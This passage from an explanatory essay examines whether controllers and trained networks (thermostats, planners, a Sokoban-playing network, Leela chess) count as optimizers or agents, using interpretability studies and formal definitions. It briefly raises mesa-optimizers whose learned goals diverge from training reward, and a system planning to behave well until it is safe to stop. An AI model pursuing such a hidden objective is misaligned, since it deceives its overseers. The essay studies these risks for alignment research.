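The difference also affects how optimization is measured. One way to measure it is by how small a target a process hits. For the eight-sequence planner this is clear, since a random choice would find the cheapest acceptable schedule one time in eight. For a thermostat, it depends on the comparison. When it is 5 °C outside, the thermostat keeps the room 15 degrees warmer than a heater that is always off, but no warmer on average than a heater locked at half power.

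The choice of definition also matters for safety, because a system that steers strongly towards the wrong thing could do serious harm without searching, although it couldn't explicitly plan to behave well until it was safe to stop. For example, a policy trained on a badly extrapolated reward model could heat a room towards 35 °C by following a simple rule. People who discuss learned systems therefore sometimes distinguish mesa-search, in which the trained system compares options, from mesa-control, in which it steers towards something by learned rules. Mesa-control could remain a problem even if researchers found a way to prevent mesa-search.

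The essay doesn't formally define selection and control. Its best candidate for the distinction is that only the end result matters in selection, while each result along the way matters in control. The essay treats this as unsatisfactory because evolution seems to be a selection process in which each result along the way matters. Another possibility is that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system. An analyst can look inside a controller for beliefs, goals and plans, or judge it from outside by its effects.

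### Searching the world, searching a model and storing the answers

Another way to divide these systems is by where they search. A system can search "in the map", by trying options in a model, or "in the territory", by trying them in the world. If both count as search, even a thermostat searches. It applies heat and measures the temperature until it passes 20.5 °C, much as a person turns a radio dial until a station comes in.

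A controller that uses a model to search over plans can reject a bad plan before it makes the room cold, but an inaccurate model can lead it to choose badly. A thermostat needs no model, but it can respond only after the room has cooled.

Optimization can also be classified by when it happens. In direct optimization, a system such as a solver works out an answer to each problem as it comes up. In amortized optimization, computation done in advance produces a function that gives answers quickly, so the initial computation is spread over all the function's later uses. Explicit MPC and neural networks that copy a planner's commands are both amortized.

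Some amortized systems may count as planning. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, ask how to describe a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They test for planning by behaviour instead of internal mechanism, using networks that play a puzzle game.

### A network that gets better with time to think

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained networks by model-free reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes, without building in a model of the game or a planning procedure.

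Their design, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board. Small filters update each square's memory using the squares around it. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), has three layers that each run three times per move, for nine rounds of calculation.

Guez and colleagues looked for three signs of planning: good results on unfamiliar puzzles, learning from little data, and improvement with more time to think. After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for a design built to simulate future moves. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points.

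*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* tested whether trained networks benefit from extra thinking time by forcing them to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a Sokoban level. The DRC networks then did about 5% better on medium-difficulty levels, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve. A lookup table wouldn't improve either, since it gives the same answer however long it waits. A solver stopped early to save time does improve with extra time, so the result is consistent with search. But a rule that takes several steps to compute could also produce it.

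### Reading a plan in the network's memory

Researchers can look for a plan inside a network by training a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict something from the network's internal activity. If a probe works, the information is present, but the network might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, did this with their own DRC(3,3) network. For each square of the board, their best probe predicted which way the network would later push a box from there. It scored 86.4 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed moves and false alarms. The probe could predict more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

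Changing the network's activity along the direction the probe found altered its action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The figure was 82.5% when a position counted as a success if any of the alternative directions worked without obviously ruining the level. A similar probe for the player's movements had much less effect, 7.1% on average. The network's actions therefore seem to depend more on its plan for the boxes than on its plan for the player.

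The plan also improved with time. The network sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Making it compute for six steps before its first move removed about 75% of these circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the networks replaced many of the circles with standing still. They conclude that the network had mostly learned to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

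Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that, to plan, an agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. It doesn't need an explicit model to predict consequences.

They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 25 with a short and a long route for a box. Turning and flipping each level gave 200 of each type. The network normally took the short route. They then added the probe's signal for "never go here" to the squares on the short route, and the signal for the right direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with signals from untrained, random probes of the same size:

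| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied a lot among the random probes. The levels were also simple and made for the experiment, while Taufeeque and colleagues tested their changes on difficult standard levels, which may partly explain why their average was lower. Still, both experiments indicate that the network acts on the plan that the probes read.

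There is less evidence that the network evaluates plans. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it seems to start with an obvious route, find that it is blocked and switch to a longer one. These examples are suggestive, but they are hand-picked illustrations, not a measurement. The plans also seem to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, as in bidirectional search.

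Taufeeque and colleagues were more doubtful in 2024. They define search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value, and they concluded with low confidence that their network doesn't do this. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the benefit of extra thinking didn't track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine in the same level. They noted that the network might still be searching with a different heuristic.

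### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights directly and reached a different conclusion in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network's memory has 96 channels, each storing one number for every square. In many of these channels, a high number on a square represents a plan to push a box, or move the player, in a particular direction from there.

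To check this, they erased the state that 59 of these "path channels" carried over from the previous step, and the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

The network builds its plan in several steps:

1. Filters recognize the boxes, the targets and the player, and start short pieces of path next to them.
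2. Other filters extend each piece by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing. These numbers can also spread back along the path and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, the one with the higher number suppresses the other.

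In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the network's memory held both at first, but one was slightly stronger and soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the filters that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others that they had trained separately.

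The filters encode which square a box reaches after a push in each direction, so they contain part of an explicit model. They don't predict a whole board, but a researcher can read this rule from them without watching the network play.

### Did they find an objective?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2025 paper that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They use "agentic" to exclude networks that only solve a prediction problem internally. They mention earlier work arguing that transformers, the networks behind language models, perform linear regression on the examples in their input and are therefore mesa-optimizers for the regression error. This regression resembles the way an adaptive controller estimates its heater's strength, since both reduce a prediction error without choosing actions to reach a goal.

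The Sokoban network at least partly meets most of the 2019 conditions. It has options, because several routes can be present at once, and it compares them, because the stronger route suppresses the weaker one. An explicitly represented objective is the hardest condition to satisfy.

The numbers in the path channels partly serve as scores. Targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network chooses the path with the higher number. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to the Q estimates of reinforcement learning. Training penalized the network 0.1 points for every step, but the numbers don't reflect the length of a route. The network usually prefers shorter routes because its filters extend all paths at about the same speed, so the short ones connect to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

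No described part of the Sokoban network takes a complete plan and returns its score. The network's preferences are partly in its learned scores and partly in the way the paths grow. A planner for the example room, by contrast, has a cost function that an engineer can read and apply to any schedule, including one the planner would never choose. The network qualifies if the definition only requires learned scores to decide between competing plans, but it doesn't clearly qualify if the definition requires an objective that can be separated from the search.

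The slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, are slightly more cautious. They still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but say only that it has "sort of a value function".

The difference between the learned preference and the training reward is harmless here because the route that connects first is usually the shortest. In the maze example with red doors, the difference was also harmless until the colours changed.

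### Looking ahead in chess

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the neural network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines the network with a tree search. Without the tree search, the network takes in a position and immediately gives a probability for each legal move, and it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

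The test used chess puzzles with a single winning line. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues replaced the network's activity on one square with its activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this on the square where the player's second move would land, such as h4, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Replacing the activity on the most sensitive other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square changed to create the altered position, lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

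The study also found a component that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting a single number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, substantially lowered the probability of the right move in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

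Out of 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Their results therefore show that Leela can look ahead when a position calls for it, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. They followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several, as search would require. They also didn't look for an objective function.

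In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence of moves. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

This network also complicates the distinction between direct and amortized optimization. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to copy the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so it is an amortized optimizer in the same sense as a network that copies a planner's heating commands. Yet it seems to have learned to do some of the looking ahead itself, so a network trained to imitate a planner may contain more than stored answers.

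However, a network could contain a working look-ahead search and still play a move that the search did not favour. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is then overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors, which are general habits from training, override the look-ahead.

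## Definitions based on behaviour and on adaptation

Several definitions of agency and optimization can be applied without looking inside a controller, by watching what it does or by changing the room and seeing how it responds. They classify the controllers quite differently from the 2019 definition, which requires an internal search.

### Purpose and prediction

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that machines can have purposes in an observable sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* credits them with treating goal-directedness as a structural property of systems that sense the gap between their present state and a target and use feedback to reduce it. By this standard, thermostats and PID loops have purposes, but a heater locked at half power doesn't, because it does the same thing at every temperature.

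The 1943 paper also graded purposeful behaviour by its order of prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, so it predicts one path. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's.

An on-off thermostat makes no predictions. A PID loop with a derivative term makes one, because it acts on a forecast of the error. The three-hour planner for the example room also makes one, of the room's temperature. The Neurothermostat needs two, because it has to forecast both the occupant's return and the temperature to warm the house before the occupant comes home. The grades apply to behaviour, so a table of a planner's stored answers gets the same grade as the planner.

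### The intentional stance as a calculation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described different stances we can take to predict what a system will do. When we take the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. When we take the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, an agent is roughly a system that we understand better by taking the intentional stance.

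Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics explains a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which would leave the stone's parabolic path unexplained. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge", because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. For a game-playing computer, the goal is much simpler to state than the mechanism. They say this holds even for the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo when it plays without any search, because its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights and its goal is just to win.

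They turned this comparison into a calculation. A "device" is a mapping from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for that goal. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability, and Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, assigned to the observed actions, and D is the same figure for the device descriptions.

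Suppose an observer watches the example room for 24 hours. The thermostat switches once an hour and heats below 20 °C, so the heater is on for 12 hours and off for the other 12. The device description has one rule for readings below 20 °C and one for all others, and the observer doesn't know beforehand which command each rule gives or how reliably. The 12 identical commands observed under each rule then have a probability of 1/13, so D is 1/13 × 1/13, or 1/169.

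For the agent description, suppose the observer considers three goals: staying near 20 °C, getting as hot as possible and getting as cold as possible. All 24 commands are the best ones for staying near 20 °C, so their probability under that goal is 1/25. The other two goals fit so badly that they add almost nothing. Since each goal starts with a weight of one third, A is 1/75, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 69%. If the observer had started with ten goals, only one of which fitted, that probability would be 40%. The thermostat is therefore a borderline case, and the verdict depends on which goals the observer considered beforehand.

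A planner that responds to changing prices gives a clearer result. Suppose it makes 48 decisions, two at each of 24 combinations of price and temperature. A device description needs a rule for every combination, so D is (1/3)²⁴, or about one in 280 billion. A description based on the goal of staying above 18 °C as cheaply as possible gives the same decisions a probability of 1/49. The observer would be practically certain that the planner is an agent, and would conclude the same about an explicit MPC table that gave the same commands.

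Orseau and colleagues ran experiments in which a triangle moved among coloured balloons on a grid. Their method classed some of its paths as those of a device and others as those of an agent. A system can still count as an agent if it changes its goal only rarely. A thermostat that aims for 17 °C at night and 20 °C by day could therefore be one agent with two goals.

They also describe an idealized version of the test that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. In that version, a device description can contain a planner and its goal, so it needs to be longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. To distinguish the two kinds of description, they suggest also penalizing descriptions that run slowly.

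Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this test. If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short for any goal to compress. The test also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify a lucky object as an agent, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

The heater locked at half power is an example of a lucky object. Suppose it has three settings (off, half and full) and the observer watches it for 24 hours while it is 5 °C outside and the room is at 20 °C. Half power is the best setting for staying near 20 °C in every hour. With the same three goals, A is again 1/75. D is 1/325, because the device description allows for three settings. The test therefore gives an 81% probability that the locked heater is an agent. If the outside temperature had dropped to −5 °C for the last 12 hours, half power would have been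 wrong in each of them, and the probability would be below one in a million. So the test can correct this error, but only if the observer happens to see weather in which half power is the wrong setting.

### Systems that return to a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, considers the controller and the room together. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when disturbed. One example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent, which still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites its estimate while it is running. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify, because a water molecule placed outside it has no tendency to go back in.

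The example room qualifies even without a controller. With the heater locked at half power and 5 °C outside, it returns to 20 °C from any starting temperature, much as a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot that wants the ball at the bottom could also lift it over a barrier, so the valley with the robot is a more robust optimizing system than the valley alone. In the same way, a controller makes the room robust against changes other than a disturbance to its temperature. The table gives the temperature at which the room settles after two such changes:

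| Controller | −4 °C outside | Heater loses a fifth of its power |
|---|---|---|
| Heater locked at half power | 11.0 °C | 17.0 °C |
| On-off thermostat | 19.5 to 20.5 °C | 19.5 to 20.5 °C |
| PI controller | 20.0 °C | 20.0 °C |
| Linear quadratic regulator, r = 100 | 17.2 °C | 18.9 °C |
| One-hour planner with a fixed model | 18.4 °C | 19.4 °C |

The planner picks the setting that its model predicts will bring the room closest to 20 °C. It is the only one of these controllers that could be searching, but the thermostat and the PI controller are more robust. The planner would close the gap if it also added its latest forecasting error to the next forecast. The planner that let the chemical reactor overheat did even worse. Although it searched at every step, it and the reactor together were not an optimizing system.

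Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Turning the dial is enough for a thermostat, and changing one stored number, the minimum temperature, is enough for a planner with a solver. Making the same change to an explicit MPC table would mean recalculating many of its stored numbers. A ball in a valley can't be redirected this way.

This definition applies to whole systems, and Flint thinks the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer. A person working to make money needs a liver, but that doesn't make the liver an optimizer of money. Likewise, the room with its thermostat is an optimizing system, but the definition doesn't determine whether the thermostat is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a gap in an otherwise insightful proposal.

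### Agents adapt when their actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The definition rests on the idea that agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to be profitable, and it would choose another if its customers became more sensitive to prices. The rock in the pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

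Their main example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice got worse, so that the mouse slipped the wrong way 75% of the time, going right would succeed only 30% of the time. A mouse that had learned this would go left instead.

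To find agents systematically, one first lists the variables. In the example room these could be the heater command, the temperature and the occupant's comfort. Each has a mechanism, which is the rule that produces it. The mechanism of the temperature is the room's physics, and the mechanism of the command is the controller's policy. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and record which of the remaining ones respond. If the policy changes when the heater works differently, draw an arrow from the temperature's mechanism to the policy.
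2. Find out which variables the system cares about for their own sake. Suppose that comfort no longer depended on the temperature. If the policy then stopped responding to changes in the heater, the temperature mattered only as a means to comfort. Changes in comfort itself should still affect the policy, unless the heater command no longer has any effect on anything.
3. Label the variables. A decision is a variable whose mechanism responds to something for its own sake, and a utility is what it responds to.

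Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best available policy, break ties consistently and have a chance to learn about each change. The mouse, for example, could learn about the ice over many trials. A change that happens only once, after the mouse has settled on a policy, doesn't count as a test. If a person and a robot share the same utility, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent.

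### The reversed heater in the example room

The example room makes it possible to calculate what each controller would do in Kenton and colleagues' test with a heater that cools. With a reversed heater, the hourly equation becomes

next T = 0.819 T + 0.906 − 5.44 u

and the best policy on a cold day is to leave the heater off. Suppose the room starts at 19 °C, with 5 °C outside.

| Controller | Setting in hour 1 | Temperature after 1 hour | Setting in hour 2 | Temperature after 5 hours |
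|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, PID loop, fixed-model MPC or frozen policy | full | 11.0 °C | full | −8.8 °C |
| Self-tuning regulator | 0.65 | 12.9 °C | off | 8.6 °C |
| Heater off throughout | off | 16.5 °C | off | 10.2 °C |

The thermostat keeps heating because the room is cold, and its heating makes the room colder. The PID loop, whose integral term starts at 0.5, also runs at full power immediately. As the room cools, its integral term keeps growing, which makes things worse.

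After an hour the planner replans, with the same model and the usual heavy penalty for falling below 18 °C. From the measured 11.0 °C, it predicts that an hour of heating will bring the room to 15.4 °C, so it heats again. A frozen policy that learned to heat cold rooms also keeps heating, and if nobody intervenes, all four controllers will take the room towards −25 °C.

The self-tuning regulator estimates the heater coefficient b from its latest reading. Its first command should have warmed the room to 20 °C, but the room cooled to 12.9 °C, so the new estimate is −5.44. Its formula then gives a setting of −1.56, and since the heater can't go below zero, the controller switches it off. Recursive least squares, starting with p = 10, would estimate b as −3.4 and lead to the same command. If sunshine later warmed the room above 23.3 °C, this controller would turn the reversed heater on to cool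 it.

The adaptation is fragile, though, because the controller learns about the heater only by running it. If someone repaired the heater overnight, the estimate would still be negative and the heater would stay off in the cold room. To detect the repair, the controller would have to run the heater now and then as an experiment, which is the probing that Feldbaum described.

Many adaptive controllers, including model reference ones, would fail the test too, because their designers assume they know the sign of the heater's effect. Online feedback optimization also fails, because its stored sensitivity of 30 degrees has the wrong sign. Extremum seeking passes without any model of the plant. If it were minimizing the squared distance from 20 °C, it would try slightly more and slightly less heat, find that less heat brought the temperature closer to 20 °C, and turn the heater down. A Q-learner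 that keeps updating its table would also stop heating eventually, after several cold and expensive days.

So passing the test has little to do with planning. The fixed-model planner fails even though it compares eight possible futures, while extremum seeking, which compares only two measurements, passes.

### Informing the planner and including its maker

The planner's failure may seem unfair, because if a technician changed its coefficient from 5.44 to −5.44, its next plan would leave the heater off. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans would usually adapt to a change if someone suitably informed them of it, for example by telling them. Typing in a new coefficient could be the planner's equivalent of being told. But the planner cannot discover by itself that the experimenter changed the heater. Whether the fixed-model planner is an agent depends on whether we see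 the technician's correction as informing the planner or as rebuilding it.

The thermostat and the explicit MPC table have no such coefficient to correct. The question does not arise for a planner that refits its own model from data, since it would estimate the negative coefficient itself.

The thermostat and the frozen policy still meet the definition if the designers or training that produced them count as part of the system, which makes the definition very broad. A bottle cap together with its designer also seems to qualify, because the designer would have made a different cap for a different bottle. In such cases the designer does most of the adapting.

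A training process can contain more than one agent. In actor-critic training, which produced the heat-pump policies described earlier, Kenton and colleagues model the actor's objective as depending only on the critic's advice, and the critic's objective as matching that advice to the real reward. If the heater changed but the critic's estimates stayed the same, the actor wouldn't adapt. At this level of detail, their procedure finds two agents. With fewer variables, it finds a single agent that tries to influence the room and the reward. They add that modelling only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence the room or the reward.

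### The choice of frame

Abel and colleagues use examples like this in a broader argument about agency. They start from four requirements: a system must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

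The result of the reversed-heater test depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the thermostat alone, reversing the heater changes the world, and the thermostat should adapt. If the system includes the heater, as it might for someone who bought the two as one appliance, the same change is a fault inside the system. Physicists know this problem from Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

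Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether something is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. If the model of the room left out the occupant's comfort, their procedure would label the temperature as the utility, and temperature would seem to be the controller's final goal.

Many different goals can fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since nothing the system does could be a mistake. Similarly, in Kalman's inverse problem for the linear quadratic regulator, different cost functions can make the same gain optimal. An observer therefore needs an extra principle to pick a goal, such as preferring simple ones, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

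On adaptation, they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A policy that maps each temperature to a heater setting is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we view the policy as one fixed function. The same applies to the controllers in the example room. The self-tuning regulator is also a fixed program, which turns a history of readings into a command. We call it adaptive because we treat b as part of the policy and the program that updates b as outside it. Someone could call a PI controller adaptive in the same way, by treating its integral term, which moves from 0.5 to 0.8 in cold weather, as part of the policy.

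The argument doesn't show that every verdict is equally good. Kenton and colleagues also say that what counts as a decision depends on the frame, but they give rules for choosing variables, such as that it should be clear how to measure and change each one. Once the frame is fixed, the experiment with the reversed heater has a definite result that anyone can check. Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness for prediction or explanation might help people choose between frames, but they leave open which principles are defensible.

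### Authority over the controller at run time

Eslami and Yu, in their paper of March 2026, define agency by what a system may change while it is running. They list four things that a controller might have authority over: its parameters, the choice of control law, the way its components connect, and its objective. Their five levels are cumulative:

1. At level 1, all four are fixed, or the controller switches between settings by a predefined rule.
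2. At level 2, the controller adapts its parameters and builds up a memory.
3. At level 3, it chooses among predefined strategies or tools. It might use simple feedback most of the time and call a planner when it predicts a large error.
4. At level 4, it rearranges its own components, for example by inserting a state estimator between the sensor and the planner.
5. At level 5, it revises its goals and designs new control structures.

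They distinguish agency from autonomy, which is the ability to act without outside intervention. A heater with a fixed control law that runs for years without human help is fully autonomous but has no agency in this sense.

Eslami and Yu don't place the controllers of the example room on this scale, but their definitions suggest where most of them belong. Thermostats, gain schedules and frozen policies would be at level 1. So would MPC with a fixed model and cost, because it chooses heater settings but doesn't change its own parameters or objective. A PID loop that retunes its gains would be at level 2, above MPC. The levels are meant for stability analysis, which explains this order, though it would look backwards to someone who equates agency with planning. A controller that changes itself is harder to prove stable than one that doesn't, and several kinds of change at once can interact.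 How much the controller computes before each command matters less, apart from the delay it causes.

Some devices are hard to place. An ordinary PID loop has a memory in its integral term, and level 2 includes memory, but Eslami and Yu say that memory isn't something a system has authority over, so level 1 seems the better fit. The boundary between levels 1 and 3 is also unclear, since calling a planner when the predicted error passes a threshold looks a lot like a predefined switching rule. A thermostat that learns its setpoint from its owner's habits changes its own target at run time, which belongs to level 5, but it can do none of the things that levels 3 and 4 require.

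### Judging what matters

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from September 2026 with no experiments, gives a stricter definition. An agent must have, at least in part, each of five elements: perception, lasting commitments, an appraisal of what matters in the present situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that revises the other four. A thermostat is not an agent under this definition because it does not meet the appraisal requirement.

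The paper then classifies systems by whether someone has given them a mandate, meaning a revocable authorization to act on that person's behalf. An agent with a mandate is a delegated agent, and one without is an autonomous agent. A system that falls short of agency is a delegated system if it has a mandate and an unmandated system if it doesn't. A thermostat in someone's home is a delegated system. By this logic, one still running in a house with no owner would be an unmandated system, although it would work in the same way.

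A planner may do better than the thermostat. To get partial credit for appraisal, a system must weigh how much a situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule, and must use something beyond the current input, such as the expected consequences of its options. The Neurothermostat did this when it priced the discomfort of each possible plan. It also had a sensor, a stored objective, limits on its furnace and new measurements every ten minutes. It could therefore plausibly pass as a delegated agent, although the term may be meant for something richer, since the theory is mainly about personal assistants that decide when to speak up or stay quiet.

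### Every controller under every definition

The table below combines these verdicts with those from the 2019 definition. "Stated" marks a verdict that the authors give, and every other entry is an inference from their definitions. The prediction column gives the order of prediction, where a 2 applies to planners that also forecast something like the occupant's return. The column on optimizing systems treats the controller and its room as one system. The last column assumes that an owner has authorized the device and can revoke the authorization. Among these controllers, only the frozen neural policy could be a mesa-optimizer.

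| Controller | Optimizer by internal search | Order of prediction | Agent or device by simplest description | Optimizing system | Reversed-heater test | Level of authority | Delegated agent or system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | no | 0 | either (stated) | yes | fails alone, passes with its designers (both stated) | 1 | system (stated) |
| PID loop | no | 0, or 1 with a derivative term | either | yes | fails | 1, arguably 2 | system |
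| Linear quadratic regulator | no | 0 | either | yes, but the target shifts with the weather | fails | 1 | system |
| Self-tuning regulator that can learn the sign | no, on a strict reading | 1 | agent, if the heater's strength varies | yes | passes | 2 | system |
| Model reference adaptive controller | no | 0 | agent, if the heater's strength varies | yes | fails | 2 | system |
| Adaptive controller with several stored models | yes, for choosing a model | 1 | agent, if the heater's strength varies | yes | passes only if one model has a reversed heater | 2 or 3 | system |
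| Extremum seeking | no | 0 | agent, if the best setting moves | yes | passes | 1 or 2 | system |
| MPC with a solver and a fixed model | yes | 1 or 2 | agent | yes, if its horizon is long enough | fails, unless a corrected model counts | 1 | possibly agent |
| Explicit MPC | no | 1 or 2 | agent | same as with a solver | fails | 1 | system |
| MPC tuned by reinforcement learning, then frozen | yes, by design | 1 or 2 | agent | yes | fails alone, passes with its training | 1 | possibly agent |
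| Frozen neural policy | only if it searches inside | 0 to 2, depending on what it learned | agent (stated for AlphaGo's policy network) | yes, in familiar conditions | fails alone, passes with its training (both stated) | 1 | system |
| Q-learner that keeps learning | its learning algorithm yes, its table no (both stated) | 1 | agent | yes | passes | 2 | possibly agent |
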